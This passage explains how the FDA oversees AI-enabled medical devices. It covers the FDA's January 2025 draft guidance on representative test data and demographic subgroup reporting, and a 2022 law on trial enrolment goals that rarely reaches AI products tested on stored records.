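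The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has mostly relied on recommendations. It issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software on 7 January 2025, about two weeks before the order. In it, the FDA asks developers to show that their test data represent the intended patients and to report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Guidance doesn't bind companies, which may help explain why fewer than half of the FDA's device summaries from 2024 gave patients' sex. A developer could also follow the subgroup advice using an M/F column without knowing where its values came from.

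In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring sponsors of many late-stage drug trials and some device studies to set enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The FDA took its draft guidance on these goals off its website in January 2025 and put it back in February under a court order. The law would apply to few AI products, since developers usually test them on stored scans and records, for which hospitals entered the demographic data years earlier.
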